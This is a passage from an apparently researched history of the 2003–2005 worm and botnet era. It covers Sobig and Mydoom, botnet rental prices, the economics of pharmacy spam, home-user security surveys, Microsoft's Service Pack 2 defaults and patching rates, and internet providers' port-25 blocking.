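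Owners had little chance of noticing an infection. The computer might run slowly or crash more often, but for many novices the first clear sign came when their internet provider cut them off. Infected computers were also hard to clean, because some malicious programs shut down anti-virus software or blocked its makers' websites. St Sauver mentions a journalist who paid $800 to have a computer cleaned when a new one cost less than $300.

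### Sobig and Mydoom

Sobig.F, one of a series of email worms called Sobig, spread in August 2003, the same month as Blaster. According to CERT/CC's *W32/Sobig.F Worm* (2003), it arrived with a subject such as "Re: Your application" and an attachment that usually ended in .pif, which Windows treats as a program. When someone opened the attachment, the worm searched the computer's files for email addresses and mailed itself to them with its own mail program, so it did not need Outlook.

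Sobig.F also had a second stage. Starting on 22 August, each infected machine was to contact 20 computers on Fridays and Sundays between 19:00 and 22:00 UTC, apparently to learn where to download more code. This would have let the worm's writers decide later what to use the machines for. Pinsent Masons' *SoBig.F thwarted, experts await SoBig.G* reported that defenders prevented this by shutting down at least 17 of the 20 computers before the first scheduled contact. The worm was also programmed to stop spreading on 10 September.

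The SANS Internet Storm Center's *SoBig Virus Update* warned that Sobig opened back doors and included proxy servers. According to eWeek's *Who Wrote Sobig?*, this meant that someone could trace spam to the infected machine, but not easily to the spammer. An anonymous report accused the maker of a bulk-mailing program of writing the worm, which he denied.

The evidence that spammers used computers infected by Sobig is mixed. A consultant at the anti-virus company Sophos told eWeek, in *SoBig.F Packs Few Design Surprises*, that the company had seen no commercial spam sent this way. But in November 2003, the security researcher Steven Bellovin described a graph showing a marked rise in spam since Sobig.F, and guessed that worms had left spam relays behind. After checking server logs and asking friends who ran small cable providers in India, a mail administrator who signed as srs (2003) agreed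 that most of the problem came from infected Windows machines on broadband, but named other programs as the worst.

Mydoom, another email worm, appeared in late January 2004. *MyDoom Leads Damaging January Attacks* (Gaudin, 2004) gives an estimate of 450,000 to 500,000 infected computers. Many of the worm's messages looked like automatic notices that an email had failed to arrive, which gave recipients a reason to open the attachment. As with Melissa and ILOVEYOU, someone had to run the attachment for the worm to infect a computer.

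The first version of Mydoom left a back door on a port between 3127 and 3198. US-CERT's *W32/MyDoom.B Virus* (2004) reports that the second version, released days later, scanned the internet for port 3127, possibly looking for machines that the first had opened. Its own back door could accept commands, run further code and forward traffic, a function that US-CERT annotated "(think SPAM)". Mydoom.B also edited a Windows file that translates website names into addresses, so that the infected computer could no longer find Microsoft's sites or those of several anti-virus companies. On 3 February it removed the entry for Microsoft's main site because it was due to flood that site with traffic that day.

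The original Mydoom was programmed to stop spreading on 12 February, but its back door had no end date, so strangers could still use infected machines after that. Naraine (2004), in *MyDoom Ends but Open Ports Attracting Mutants*, reported that analysts expected other attackers to use the open ports.

### The rental market

Spammers could rent hijacked machines without infecting anything themselves. The advertised prices vary so much that no single going rate emerges:

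| Offer | Price | Price per machine |
|---|---|---|
| 4,000 proxies for a week | $50 | about 1 cent |
| 1,000 "fast" proxies for a week | $600 | 60 cents |
| 20,000 hijacked PCs, rental period not given | $2,000–3,000 | 10–15 cents |
| 10,000–30,000 hijacked PCs for an hour | from $100 | about 0.3–1 cent |

The first two offers come from *Spammer readme* (2005) by McWilliams, who had written a book about spammers. The third was a June posting on a spammers' forum, and Granneman's *Prices for zombies in the Underground* reproduces it from a press report. Collier's *One very illegal summer job* (2004) relays the last from a Reuters interview with Scotland Yard's computer crime unit. In MIT Technology Review's *When Bot Nets Attack* (2004), a manager at the security company Symantec also gave an average price of $100 an hour for several thousand machines.

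Some botnet owners were not seeking money. Leyden's *Botnet Used to Boost Online Gaming Scores* describes teenagers who infected 30,000 PCs with a worm called Randex and used them to collect points in an online game. The police investigation began with a tip that British virus writers were selling the addresses of hijacked PCs to would-be spammers.

Sources disagree about how many of the rented machines came from the famous worms. MessageLabs reported that most of the viruses it intercepted in the first half of 2004, including Mydoom, Netsky and Bagle, could be used to distribute spam. McWilliams had promoted the same idea in his book but changed his mind. Netsky was the biggest worm of 2004 and left no back door. People who monitored botnets told him that most hijacked machines were infected by other hijacked machines. A bot scanned for vulnerable computers, broke into them and reported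 each success to its controller's chat channel. Bots sometimes used the back doors that worms had opened, but did not depend on them.

McWilliams also asked several security experts how they would build a spam botnet quickly. None chose an email worm, and most preferred to plant an attack on a web page that would silently infect visitors with flawed browsers. A worm that made the news attracted the police and anti-virus companies, which was bad for a business that depended on owners not knowing their computers were infected.

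But Symantec counted 30,000 PCs a day joining botnets in the first half of 2004, up from about 2,000 six months earlier. MarkJ's *30,000 PC's Turned Into Zombies Daily* (2004) reports that the peak of 75,000 in one day came while the creators of Mydoom and Bagle were releasing rival versions. The worms probably supplied machines in bursts, while the quieter methods kept adding them between outbreaks. However they were infected, home PCs sent much of the spam. Security companies' estimates ranged from one-third to two-thirds in early 2004, according to the Chicago Tribune's *Spammers Exploit High-Speed Connections* (2004), and St Sauver cites an estimate of 80 percent a year later.

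### What one spam campaign earned

Nobody seems to have properly measured how many people bought from spam in 2003–2005. Kanich and colleagues, in their 2008 study, knew of no well-documented earlier figure. In the best-known anecdote, from a 2003 newspaper investigation, one spammer sent ten million messages for a herbal stimulant and had a sale rate of 0.00036, which would be 3,600 sales.

The 2008 study measured how often spam led to a sale by infiltrating the Storm botnet. Storm's controllers relayed instructions through some infected computers to others that sent the spam. The researchers infected computers of their own, which Storm then used as eight of these relays. They changed the links in the spam passing through so that they led to the researchers' own copy of the advertised pharmacy. When a visitor clicked "Checkout", the site showed an error page and the researchers counted a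 sale. The study added no spam to what Storm would have sent anyway.

Over 26 days, the campaign sent 347,590,389 emails. The recipients' mail servers accepted an estimated 82.7 million, or 24 percent, and spam filters hid many of those. The pharmacy received 10,522 visits, and 28 visitors tried to buy something, about one for every 12.4 million emails sent. Their attempted purchases totaled $2,731.88.

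The profit from a million messages is

1,000,000 × r × m − c

where r is the share of messages that lead to a sale, m is what the spammer earns per sale, and c is the cost of sending the million. The average purchase was about $98. Spammers usually worked on commission for a pharmacy, and at a commission of half, m is about $49. The income is then $3.93 per million messages. Kanich and colleagues put the retail price of sending a million at a little under $80, so a spammer who paid it would lose about $76 on every million. Breaking even at that price would take one sale per 610,000 messages, 20 times the observed rate.

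Since Storm kept sending pharmacy spam, Kanich and colleagues suspected that its operators were selling the products themselves and so did not pay the retail price for sending spam. They estimated that they had seen 1.5 percent of the botnet, which would put the pharmacy's revenue at around $7,000 a day, or $3.5 million a year if the campaign ran all year. They warned against applying their rates to other campaigns. The estimate relied on only 28 attempted purchases, so chance alone could have moved it by a third in either direction, and nobody knows whether those 28 buyers would have paid.

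Such a campaign could also have been profitable with the cheapest rentals of 2005. At $3.93 in revenue per million messages, a spammer who rented 4,000 machines for $50 would recover the rent after 12.7 million messages, or about 450 per machine per day for a week. Storm's machines received an average of 11,000 pharmacy messages each to send during the study. This calculation mixes prices and response rates from different years and leaves out other costs, such as address lists. These cost as little as $5 per million addresses, more than the revenue from a million messages, so a spammer had to use a list several times to make a profit. But response rates were probably higher in 2005, when filters had had less time to improve, which would have made this easier.

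Storm recruited new machines much more easily than it found customers. In another campaign, its emails promised an electronic postcard that recipients could see by installing a program. The researchers substituted a harmless program, and 83.7 million messages led 316 people to run it, or one per 265,000 messages. Each message was about 47 times as likely to recruit a computer as a pharmacy message was to gain a customer. Kanich and colleagues estimated that the whole botnet could add 3,500 to 8,500 machines a day this way.

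*The Economics of Spam* (Rao and Reiley, 2012) estimates that spam cost American firms and consumers almost $20 billion a year, while spammers and the merchants they advertised took in about $200 million worldwide. Most of the cost fell on people who could not charge the sender, including the owners of the infected computers that sent the spam.

### Spam's share of all email

The longest series for these years comes from MessageLabs, which calculated spam's share of the email it scanned for customers. The last column converts that share, s, into spam messages per legitimate message, s/(1 − s).

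| Year | January to June | Whole year | Spam per legitimate message |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2002 | 1.5% | not found | 0.02 (first half) |
| 2003 | 37.9% | 40% | 0.7 |
| 2004 | 63.5% | 72.3% | 2.6 |
| 2005 | not found | 68.6% | 2.2 |

The half-year figures come from Pinsent Masons, the 2003 average from Pew Research Center's *Email users get more spam*, and the 2004 and 2005 averages from ClickZ's *The Deadly Duo*. These customers were businesses that had bought protection from spam, and may have received more of it than others. The rise from 1.5 to 37.9 percent within a year is so large that a change in the customers or in the counting may account for part of it. Monthly values also varied widely. Pinsent Masons' *Downturn in inappropriate e-mails* gives 94.5 percent for July 2004 and 84.2 percent for August, a fall from about 17 spam messages per legitimate one to about 5.

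Other counts are closer to MessageLabs' in level than in trend. MessageLabs' share fell slightly between 2004 and 2005, while the others rose. The rival company Postini reported 77 percent in March 2004 and 87 percent a year later, according to ClickZ's *Deadly Duo* (2005). A department of Toronto Metropolitan University, which did not sell filters, measured 27 percent on its mail server in 2004 and 71 percent around the end of 2005.

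The worms can explain only part of the growth in spam, because spam already made up more than a third of MessageLabs' mail before Sobig.F and Mydoom appeared. Spammers had been sending in bulk through open relays and proxies, and hijacked PCs let them continue as administrators closed those routes.

### Sasser, Zotob and spyware

Network worms still appeared in 2004 and 2005, and owners had less time to patch against them. They had six months before Slammer and 26 days before Blaster. Sasser, which like Blaster entered through a flaw in a Windows service, appeared around the start of May 2004, less than three weeks after Microsoft released the patch. Zotob followed in August 2005, less than a week after its patch, and mainly infected Windows 2000 machines. A household that patched once a month now had little protection, which strengthened the case for automatic updates.

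Neither worm matched Blaster's reach among home users. In December 2005, four months after Zotob, *Two Years Later, Blaster Worm Still Squirming* (Naraine, 2005) still called Sasser the last big network worm attack. By then, Microsoft's removal tool was deleting about 500 copies of Blaster a day. A Microsoft manager attributed these infections to people who had reinstalled Windows from the original disc and so lost the patch.

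Meanwhile spyware, software that secretly records what a computer's user does, became a more common problem than worms. It often came with a free program or through a flawed browser, and its makers earned money from advertising. Surveys usually counted it together with adware, which shows advertisements. Pew Research Center (2005) found that 43 percent of American internet users, about 59 million adults, reported having had spyware or adware on their home computer. Advertisers paid commissions for installations, and Stewart told McWilliams that botnet operators were giving up spam rentals to install adware on the machines they controlled. A PC that was useless for sending spam because its address was on every block list could still show advertisements.

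### What owners believed and what technicians found

In the autumns of 2004 and 2005, America Online (AOL), then a large internet provider, and the National Cyber Security Alliance (NCSA), a non-profit that promoted awareness of online threats, sent technicians into American homes. The technicians asked people about their computers, then examined the machines. The 2004 study covered 329 homes according to MediaPost's *Just An Online Minute... Cyber Security Study* (2004), though press agencies reported 326. AOL/NCSA (2005) covered 354 homes, 225 with broadband and 129 with dial-up.

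| | 2004: believed | 2004: found | 2005: believed | 2005: found |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anti-virus software installed | not found | 85% | 81% | 83% |
| Anti-virus updated in the past week | not found | 33% | about 56% | 44% |
| Firewall running | 63% | 33% | 67% | 78% |
| Spyware or adware present | 53% | 80% | 46% | 61% |
| Active virus present | not found | 19% | 11% | 12% |

The share of participants who felt very or somewhat safe from online threats rose from 77 percent in 2004 to 83 percent in 2005. The 2004 figures come from ClickZ's *Online Safety*, Pew Research Center and, for viruses, The Register (2005).

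Most people were right about whether they had anti-virus software, but fewer were right about whether it was up to date, and new worms could get past an old version. They knew least about spyware. After the 2005 scan, technicians showed 216 people the spyware on their machines, and 92 percent had not known that all of it was there. About 62 percent of homes had an anti-spyware program, yet 61 percent had spyware.

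In 2004, about half of those who thought they had a firewall did not, while in 2005 more people had one than knew it. The reported share of homes with a firewall rose from 33 to 78 percent in that year, which is hard to believe. In 2005, 71 percent of the firewalls were hardware only, probably built into the routers that households used to share a connection, and the 2004 technicians may not have counted those. If so, the study overstated the danger in 2004 and the improvement since. Of the firewalls found in 2005, 28 percent had open ports, so having one was not always enough.

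The samples were also not clearly representative. An independent firm chose the 2004 participants. CBS News described them as a cross-section of internet users, but another version of the same agency report, on the Information Security News mailing list, described them all as AOL subscribers. The 2005 participants lived in a dozen states and metropolitan areas. The organisers also had an interest in drawing attention to the problem.

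The studies show that many owners did not know the condition of their own machines, but not that inexperience caused the infections. In 2005, 63 percent of the participants called themselves novices of some kind and 8 percent experts, but AOL and NCSA did not publish infection rates for each group. The participants had been online for eight years on average, so most were not newcomers. Technicians found spyware in 69 percent of homes with children under 18 and 58 percent of the others. They found viruses on 16 percent of dial-up machines and 9 percent of broadband ones, although broadband computers were exposed all day. Broadband homes more often had a firewall (89 percent against 60) and anti-virus software (87 percent against 76). Spyware was about equally common in both, and a firewall does little to stop it when the user installs it along with something else.

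## 2002–2006: Microsoft changes its defaults

Microsoft had the main remedies for network worms well before Blaster appeared in August 2003. Windows ME could check for patches automatically from 2000, and Windows XP had included a firewall since 2001, but most home users had to find both and switch them on. Microsoft changed these defaults with Service Pack 2 (SP2), a large Windows XP update released in August 2004, more than five years after Melissa.

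### Why Microsoft waited

Ross Anderson, a computer scientist at the University of Cambridge, offered an economic explanation in *Why Information Security is Hard* (2001). He argued that trouble is likely when the people who could protect a system are not the ones who suffer when it fails. His first example was cash machine fraud. When an American customer disputed a withdrawal, the bank had to prove the customer wrong. In Britain, Norway and the Netherlands, the customer had to prove the bank wrong, which was almost impossible, so banks there became careless and eventually faced epidemics of fraud. American banks had much less fraud and spent less on security.

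Most of the cost of a hijacked PC also fell on people other than its owner. Anderson cited the economist Hal Varian, who thought that people might pay $100 for anti-virus software to protect themselves, but probably not even $1 to stop somebody using their computers to attack Amazon or Microsoft. Microsoft did not pay for the damage either, because software licences generally disclaimed the vendor's liability.

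Customers might have rewarded a vendor for safer software if they had been able to recognise it. Anderson illustrated the problem with a market of 100 good used cars worth $3,000 each and 100 bad ones worth $1,000 each, in which only the sellers know which is which. Buyers offer the average, $2,000. At that price nobody sells a good car, and once buyers notice, the price falls to $1,000. A software company that spends more on security is like the owner of a good car. Official certificates did not solve the problem, because under the main international scheme the vendor chose and paid the evaluator, so it had a reason to look for a lenient one.

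Compatibility, by contrast, was easy to see and sold products. An operating system becomes more valuable as more people use it and more companies write programs for it, so one system tends to win the market. To win, a company needs to release early and please outside developers. Anderson therefore considered the attitude "we'll ship it on Tuesday and get it right by version 3" perfectly rational. Strict security would have made programs harder to write. Windows NT did have controls on what each program could reach, but most applications ran with an administrator's rights, so the controls had little effect. According to O'Reilly's *Security, Firewalls, and Service Pack 2*, Microsoft left some openings in XP for convenience, for example so that a company's administrators could contact its PCs across the network.

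Anderson's argument explains why Microsoft delayed better than it explains why the delay ended, since nobody had made the company liable for worms by 2004. Two other explanations can be inferred from the timing. Microsoft had already won the market, so developers could not easily leave if it made their work harder. Worms had also begun to hurt Microsoft directly. Blaster was meant to flood the company's update site, and as Herring recalls in *AI Attack Slop*, its code contained a message to Bill Gates, Microsoft's chairman, that ended "Stop making money and fix your software!!"

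### The Trustworthy Computing memo and monthly patches

In January 2002, Gates sent all employees a memo called *Trustworthy Computing*, in which he asked them to choose security over new features whenever the two conflicted. Microsoft then stopped developing new Windows features for about two months while thousands of staff trained in secure programming and searched the existing code for flaws.

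Anderson had published a calculation that shows how little such a search can achieve by itself. Suppose a product has a million flaws, and a tester needs a billion hours on average to find any given one. An attacker who tests for 1,000 hours a year finds about one flaw. A defender who tests for 10 million hours finds 10,000, and the chance that the attacker's flaw is among them is 1 percent. Anderson gives 100,000 flaws and 10 percent, but finding that many would take 100 million hours, so his assumptions are worse for the defender than he claimed. Only some flaws matter for security, which makes the attacker's work harder, but Anderson thought the defender would still need far more effort.

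Microsoft released Windows Server 2003 in April 2003, after the Windows review, but that version still had the flaw that Blaster exploited four months later.

In October 2003 Microsoft also began releasing its patches together on the second Tuesday of each month. *Assessing the Risk of AI-Enabled Computer Worms* (Halstead and Righetti, 2026) describes this policy as an explicit response to the major worms. *Anyone Else Seeing this Error?* (Jenkins, Kalligeros and colleagues, 2020) reports a theory that Microsoft chose Tuesday to leave administrators Monday to deal with problems from the weekend. But attackers could also plan around the schedule. They compared the patched files with the old ones to find the flaw, then attacked computers without the patch, so people began to call the following day "Exploit Wednesday".

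### How administrators treated a known flaw

A monthly schedule helps only if people install the patches. On 30 July 2002, the developers of OpenSSL, free software that many websites use to encrypt connections, announced a flaw that let an attacker take over a web server. *Security holes... Who cares?* (Rescorla, 2003) measured how quickly people patched their servers after the announcement. Rescorla searched Google for 10,000 random dictionary words to find encrypted sites and found 891 servers that used OpenSSL. Twice a day he sent each one a message that was one byte too long, which patched servers rejected and unpatched servers accepted without harm.

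After one week, administrators had fixed 23 percent of the servers, and after two weeks less than a third. When a worm called Slapper began to exploit the flaw on 13 September, 45 days after the announcement, almost 60 percent were still vulnerable. Rescorla fitted the first four weeks with the curve

V = 36·e^(−0.11t) + 60

where V is the vulnerable percentage and t the number of days. The first term halves about every six days, so those who were going to patch did it quickly. The 60 is the share that apparently would not have patched at all without a worm. Slapper prompted a second round of fixes, but in November three in ten of the affected systems were still vulnerable, as Lemos (2002) reported in *Security holes aren't being filled*.

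Rescorla had expected these administrators to do better than average, because they had chosen security software and mostly ran Unix. Some had good reasons to wait. The first corrected version contained a new flaw that let an attacker crash the server, and many may have preferred to patch only once an attack was circulating. But they could also have blocked the attack simply by switching off an obsolete version of the encryption protocol in the server's settings. Administrators appeared to have done this on no more than 10 of the 891 servers. Over 90 percent of the vendors' notices did not explain that only this old version was affected.

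Servers run by small operators were much more likely to remain vulnerable. Four weeks after the announcement, 71 percent of servers whose operators had one to four servers in the sample were still vulnerable, compared with 15 percent of the 69 servers at Verio, a large hosting company. One decision at Verio could protect dozens of sites whose owners might never have heard of the flaw.

Herring, who now works for a security company, describes the opposite situation at the US Naval Postgraduate School in California. In 2002 the school had no firewalls protecting its computers and no procedure for distributing patches. After Blaster, staff had to rebuild hundreds of machines. When Microsoft announced the next serious flaw, in April 2004, Herring wrote a program that broke into the school's unpatched computers through that flaw and installed the patch. Sasser arrived 17 days after the announcement,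 and the school did not have to rebuild its machines again.

### What Service Pack 2 did to a worm like Blaster

Microsoft reworked Windows XP SP2 around security after the summer of 2003, according to *Microsoft 106 Million Downloads of Windows XP SP2* (Bekker, 2004). The most important change against network worms was turning the firewall on by default.

Blaster began an infection by sending a connection request to port 135. If the firewall was running, Windows discarded the request because the computer had not contacted the sender first. The attack never reached the flawed service, so the firewall blocked it even on unpatched computers. Microsoft's *Here's why SP2 is such an important update for Windows XP* explains that SP2 also started the firewall before the network connection, which closed a gap during startup.

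The second change concerned patches. After installing SP2, users saw a screen asking them to turn on Automatic Updates before they could log in, though The Independent noted that they could put off the decision. *Planet Scale Software Updates* (Gkantsidis, Karagiannis and colleagues, 2006) reports that once the feature was on, the computer contacted Microsoft every 18 to 22 hours, or within minutes of starting up if it had missed a check. At that rate, a computer that was always on would have checked about 30 times in the 26 days between Microsoft's patch and Blaster.

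Neither change did much about worms that relied on the user. Before SP2, eWeek's *A Default to Safety* argued that automatic updates would have greatly reduced the impact of Blaster but had no effect on Sobig, which needed no flaw to spread. US-CERT's *Security Improvements in Windows XP Service Pack 2* (2004) describes how SP2 checked dangerous email attachments more consistently and let people read messages as plain text. SP2 also added memory protection that made it harder to run code through a buffer overflow. Anderson had named a single fix for a whole class of flaws as one exception to his arithmetic, and the memory protection was a partial fix of that kind.

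SP2 protected the computers that had it, but did little for the rest. In the growth equation, a worm's speed depends on how many vulnerable machines it can reach. Blaster's infections first doubled every 9 minutes, while the number of active machines later halved every 12 hours, 80 times slower. The worm would have died out from the start only if people had cleaned machines faster than it infected new ones, which would have required protecting about 79 of every 80 vulnerable machines. Protecting 60 percent would have raised the doubling time only from 9 minutes to about 22, and Blaster would still have reached most of the unprotected machines within a day. The calculation is rough because Blaster did not pick its targets entirely at random and people may clean machines faster during an outbreak.

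### Did the share of up-to-date users rise from 5 to 90 percent?

Halstead and Righetti, of the Centre for the Governance of AI, write that the 2004 change raised the share of up-to-date XP users from 5 to 90 percent. They took the numbers from Jenkins and colleagues, who cite the study by Gkantsidis and colleagues. Jenkins and colleagues call the new default opt-out, while Halstead and Righetti call it "opt-in". The screen The Independent saw was in between, because it asked every user to turn the feature on but let them put off the decision.

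The 90 percent figure in the 2006 study covers only computers that contacted Microsoft's update service. The researchers, most of them at Microsoft, analysed the service's records and found that more than 90 percent of the users of these computers had every security patch. By then nearly all contacts came from Automatic Updates. The records left out any computer whose owner had never turned the feature on and never visited the update site. The figure therefore shows that automatic updating worked where it was on, but not how many XP computers had it on.

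The spread of SP2 gives a better idea of how many computers got the new default:

| Time | Copies of SP2 distributed | Share of XP computers |
|---|---|---|
| 17 September 2004 | 20 million | not found |
| October 2004 | 106 million | about 40% |
| July 2005 | 218 million | 58.8% |
| More than a year after release | over 250 million | just under 70% |

The first two rows come from Bekker's 2004 report. The third comes from *Windows XP SP2 Penetration Hits 60 Percent* (Bekker, 2005), which compares Microsoft's count with the research firm IDC's estimate of 371 million XP installations. The last row is an installation rate that a Microsoft executive gave to eWeek. The earlier shares are less certain, because a person could download a copy without installing it, or use one disc to install it on several computers.

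Suppose that 90 percent of the computers with SP2 were up to date and 5 percent of the others. In mid-2005 the share of all XP computers would then have been

0.588 × 90% + 0.412 × 5% ≈ 55%

and with SP2 on 70 percent of computers it would have been about 65 percent. Microsoft's own count points the same way. About a year after Sasser, a manager told eWeek, for its article *Sasser*, that 200 million customers were applying patches automatically, which would be 54 percent of IDC's total if all of them used XP. The rise was therefore probably from a low level to somewhat over half within a year.

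### Infections by version of Windows

Microsoft's removal tool ran monthly on computers that used its update service and recorded the Windows version of each infected machine. In a 2005 case study, which Naraine reported, 79 percent of Blaster removals were on the original XP, 21 percent were on XP with Service Pack 1, and almost none were on SP2. By then more than half of XP computers had SP2, so if those computers had caught Blaster as often as the others, they would have accounted for more than half of the removals. Matthew Braverman, the Microsoft manager who wrote the study, was surprised to find any on SP2. He thought other malicious programs, such as ones that arrived by email, had installed the worm on those machines.

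The pattern for Sasser was similar, and most of the 25 families of malicious software in the study were found mainly on XP computers without either service pack. People who installed SP2 may also have been more careful in other ways, which could explain part of the difference. This matters less for Blaster, because the firewall blocked its main route however careful the owner was.

A second report in June 2006 found that back doors and bots were the most common threats. CRN's *Backdoors, Bots Biggest Threats To Windows* gave an overall rate of one infected computer in 311 and noted that the tool ran mostly on XP SP2 and not at all on Windows 98. That rate is too low even for the computers the tool examined, because it appears to divide by runs of the tool instead of by computers. A Microsoft employee's summary, *Sony rookit on 1/4 million PCs*, lists 5.7 million cleaned computers and nearly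 1.8 billion runs over 15 months, or about one cleaned computer per 316 runs. The tool ran on 270 million separate computers in March 2006, so about 2 percent of computers, or one in 47, would have been cleaned at least once in those 15 months.

Some of the improvement came before SP2. Microsoft told eWeek that recovery had taken 38 days after Blaster and 5 after Sasser, which struck three months before SP2 came out. The company's faster response, and customers who had learned from Blaster, must explain that change. SP2's advantage also faded without further patches. Microsoft reported that in the two years after it stopped supporting SP2, XP machines running it had an infection rate 66 percent higher than those with Service Pack 3.

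### Broken programs and missed machines

Turning on the firewall and tightening other settings broke software that relied on the old settings. Directions on Microsoft (2004), an analysis firm, warned that the changes were incompatible with many applications, and Redmond Channel Partner's *Slow Corporate Rollout for Windows XP SP2* (2005) reported problems in dozens of them. Microsoft let organisations block the automatic download of SP2 for 240 days, until 12 April 2005. As that date approached, only 24 percent of corporate XP computers had SP2, according to a study covered by Redmond Channel Partner and eWeek's *Push Is Coming to Shove for XP SP2 Deployment*.

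Microsoft said that less than 1 percent of business users had the official block turned on, eWeek reported, and many larger companies did not need it because they distributed software with their own tools. Microsoft representatives told ITPro Today, for *Understanding the Windows XP SP2 Blocking Mechanism*, that the flood of support calls they had expected never came. They had an interest in saying so, but home installations kept rising, which suggests that most households coped.

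The security work also helped delay Windows Vista, the successor to XP, which went on sale to consumers in January 2007, more than five years after XP. Microsoft had moved developers from Vista to SP2. The other cause was that Microsoft discarded much of Vista's early code in 2004 and started again.

SP2 reached the most careless owners last. Microsoft sent it automatically only to people who had already turned on Automatic Updates, and they could still refuse it by declining the licence agreement. Someone who had ignored the setting in 2001 had to act in 2004 to get SP2, or buy a new computer. Nazario, a security engineer quoted by Naraine, believed that the remaining Blaster infections were mostly on the computers of home users with dial-up connections who had never got around to patching. SP2 adoption was around 75 percent in Japan, Germany and France, but in the 50 percent range in Spain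 and in Korea, where owners had also been slow to patch against Code Red.

Microsoft did not offer an equivalent update for older versions of Windows. In *Microsoft Needs to Secure All Users*, eWeek columnist Rapoza (2004) claimed that SP2 improved security for only 10 percent of Windows users and asked for a similar package for Windows 2000. Many readers disputed the figure, and it looks too low. If 106 million copies covered 40 percent of XP computers, there were about 265 million of them. For those to be only 10 percent of Windows computers, the total would have to be about 2.65 billion, more than 17 years of PC production at the 2003 rate. But Rapoza was right about the risk to the other users, and most of the readers who wrote in were IT managers with no plans to move to XP. Eleven months later, Zotob spread mainly among computers running Windows 2000.

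## 2000–2010: Internet providers, spam law and prosecutions

Service Pack 2 protected only the computers that had it installed. Internet providers could also protect customers who had never heard of it, because all of a home computer's internet traffic passed through their equipment.

### Blocking worms on the way in

Slammer was close to an ideal target for a filter. Moore and colleagues point out that operators could easily recognise its packets and that the port it attacked, 1434, carried little essential traffic. Operators' filters relieved the congestion within an hour but came too late to limit infection. If Slammer had stopped scanning after ten minutes, operators would have needed hours or days just to identify the attack, and would never have found many of the infected machines. If it had attacked the port used for web traffic, blocking that port might have done more harm than the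 worm.

To prevent infections, a filter had to be in place before the worm appeared, on a port that customers could do without. After Blaster, many providers permanently blocked port 135 and other Windows ports for home customers, few of whom needed those services across the internet. People behind such filters reported longer survival times, which suggests that the blocking worked. The filters could not stop an infected laptop from attacking other computers in the same house or office, since that traffic never reached the provider.

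HITB's *Zombie Machines, Port Blocking, Confusion And Large Bills* (2004) relays a report that the British provider NTL had begun blocking several ports for all its customers without warning. Comcast, a large American cable company, had avoided doing this because it expected calls from confused customers to cost too much.

### Port 25 and outgoing spam

Normally a home computer sends an email to its provider's mail server, which passes it to the recipient's mail server through port 25. A hijacked PC could connect directly to the recipients' servers instead, so the owner's provider could not count or scan the messages. If the provider blocked outgoing connections to port 25, the spam had to go through the provider's own server.

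Comcast had about six million broadband customers in 2004. In March it began warning owners of infected computers that it would disconnect them unless they installed security software (Haley, 2004, *ISP Gets Tough With 'Zombie' Customers*). In May a Comcast engineer told a meeting of an anti-spam group, "We're the biggest spammer on the Internet." He said that customers sent about 800 million messages a day, of which only 100 million passed through the company's mail servers (McCullagh, 2004, *Invasion of Comcast spam zombies*). Almost all the rest was spam from hijacked PCs, an average of more than 100 messages a day per customer.

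In June 2004, Comcast began blocking port 25, but only for customers whose connections were sending large amounts of mail. Other providers had blocked it for all customers for years, according to *Recent Spam-Fighting Developments*, an August 2004 USENIX column for system administrators. The columnist preferred Comcast's method because it spared customers who ran their own mail servers responsibly.

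Techdirt's *Comcast's Port Blocking Starting To Work* (2004) reported at the end of June that spam from Comcast's network had fallen by 35 percent in about a month. If that drop applied to all 700 million messages, about 455 million a day remained. The following April, Rand (2005), who studied spam sources, told a network operators' mailing list that Comcast's markets without the block sent more spam than those with it. Rand's comparison is better evidence than the 35 percent drop because it compares parts of one company at the same time. But Rand also agreed with another list member that malicious programs were already getting around the block by sending through the providers' own servers.

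Providers could respond by limiting how many messages each customer sent. According to the US Federal Trade Commission's 2005 report to Congress, *Effectiveness and Enforcement of the CAN-SPAM Act*, one unnamed provider said that port blocking and these limits together had brought the share of spam sent by hijacked PCs on its network close to zero in 2004. But *The Role of Internet Service Providers in Botnet Mitigation* (Van Eeten, Bauer and colleagues, 2010) describes several networks where spam dropped after port blocking and returned to its old volume within about a month. Each hijacked machine sent so few messages through the provider's server that the limits did not catch it.

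Even where a network's spam stayed low, the spammers may have sent it from somewhere else. Frankenberger (2010) accepted on the operators' list that port blocking reduced spam from the networks that used it, but asked for evidence that the whole internet received any less. Ramasubramanian (2010) replied that filtered networks still had hijacked machines, which sent spam by other means, such as webmail or social networks.

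Brazil tested port 25 blocking on a national scale. *Fighting Internet spam in Brazil* (Souza and Monteiro, 2017) explains that foreign networks had refused mail from whole ranges of Brazilian addresses. *Port 25 Management in Brazil* (Faulhaber and Hoepers, 2013) reports that more than 90 percent of the spam leaving the country originated abroad, so foreign spammers were mostly using Brazilian computers to pass it on. Brazil's Internet Steering Committee launched its programme in 2005, but the deadline for blocking was March 2013. Email providers first had to move at least 90 percent of their customers to port 587 so that legitimate mail would keep working. The committee also had to win over telephone companies, consumer organisations and the telecoms regulator.

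In 2009 Brazil topped the Composite Blocking List, a block list of addresses that had sent spam in the previous ten days, with more than a million addresses, or 17 percent of the total. After the blocking it had fewer than 110,000, or 2 percent, according to CGI.br's own assessment, *Brazil no longer in the list of top 10 countries*. Based on those percentages, the worldwide total was roughly 6 million addresses before and 5.5 million after, though rounding makes the second figure uncertain. Brazil's count fell by about 900,000, apparently much more than the world total, which fits Frankenberger's suspicion that spammers moved elsewhere. The list also counted only machines that sent spam directly, so many of the missing Brazilian computers may still have been infected. Faulhaber and Hoepers argue that the block at least made them less valuable on the underground market, since spammers could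 no longer use them to deliver mail directly.

### Refusing mail at the other end

A mail server that checks a block list can refuse a connection before the message arrives. Some providers told the FTC that they turned away more than 80 percent of incoming mail traffic this way, then filtered the rest by content. In the summer of 2005, FTC staff posted new email addresses on websites where spammers would collect them, and counted the spam that reached the inboxes. One free webmail service blocked 86 percent of the spam, and a second blocked 95 percent.

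These filters protected readers but did not reduce the number of hijacked machines. Businesses spent nearly $1 billion on anti-spam products in 2004. But block lists gave the sending provider a reason to act, because its innocent customers called the help desk when other servers refused their mail.

Anyone could write any address in an email's "from" line, a problem that sender authentication addressed. Under one scheme, Sender Policy Framework (SPF), the owner of a domain such as aol.com publishes a list of the computers allowed to send its mail. A server that receives a message from "bob@aol.com" checks the sending computer against AOL's list and can refuse the message if that computer isn't listed. AOL adopted SPF in December 2003. Yahoo's DomainKeys instead used a cryptographic signature on each message.

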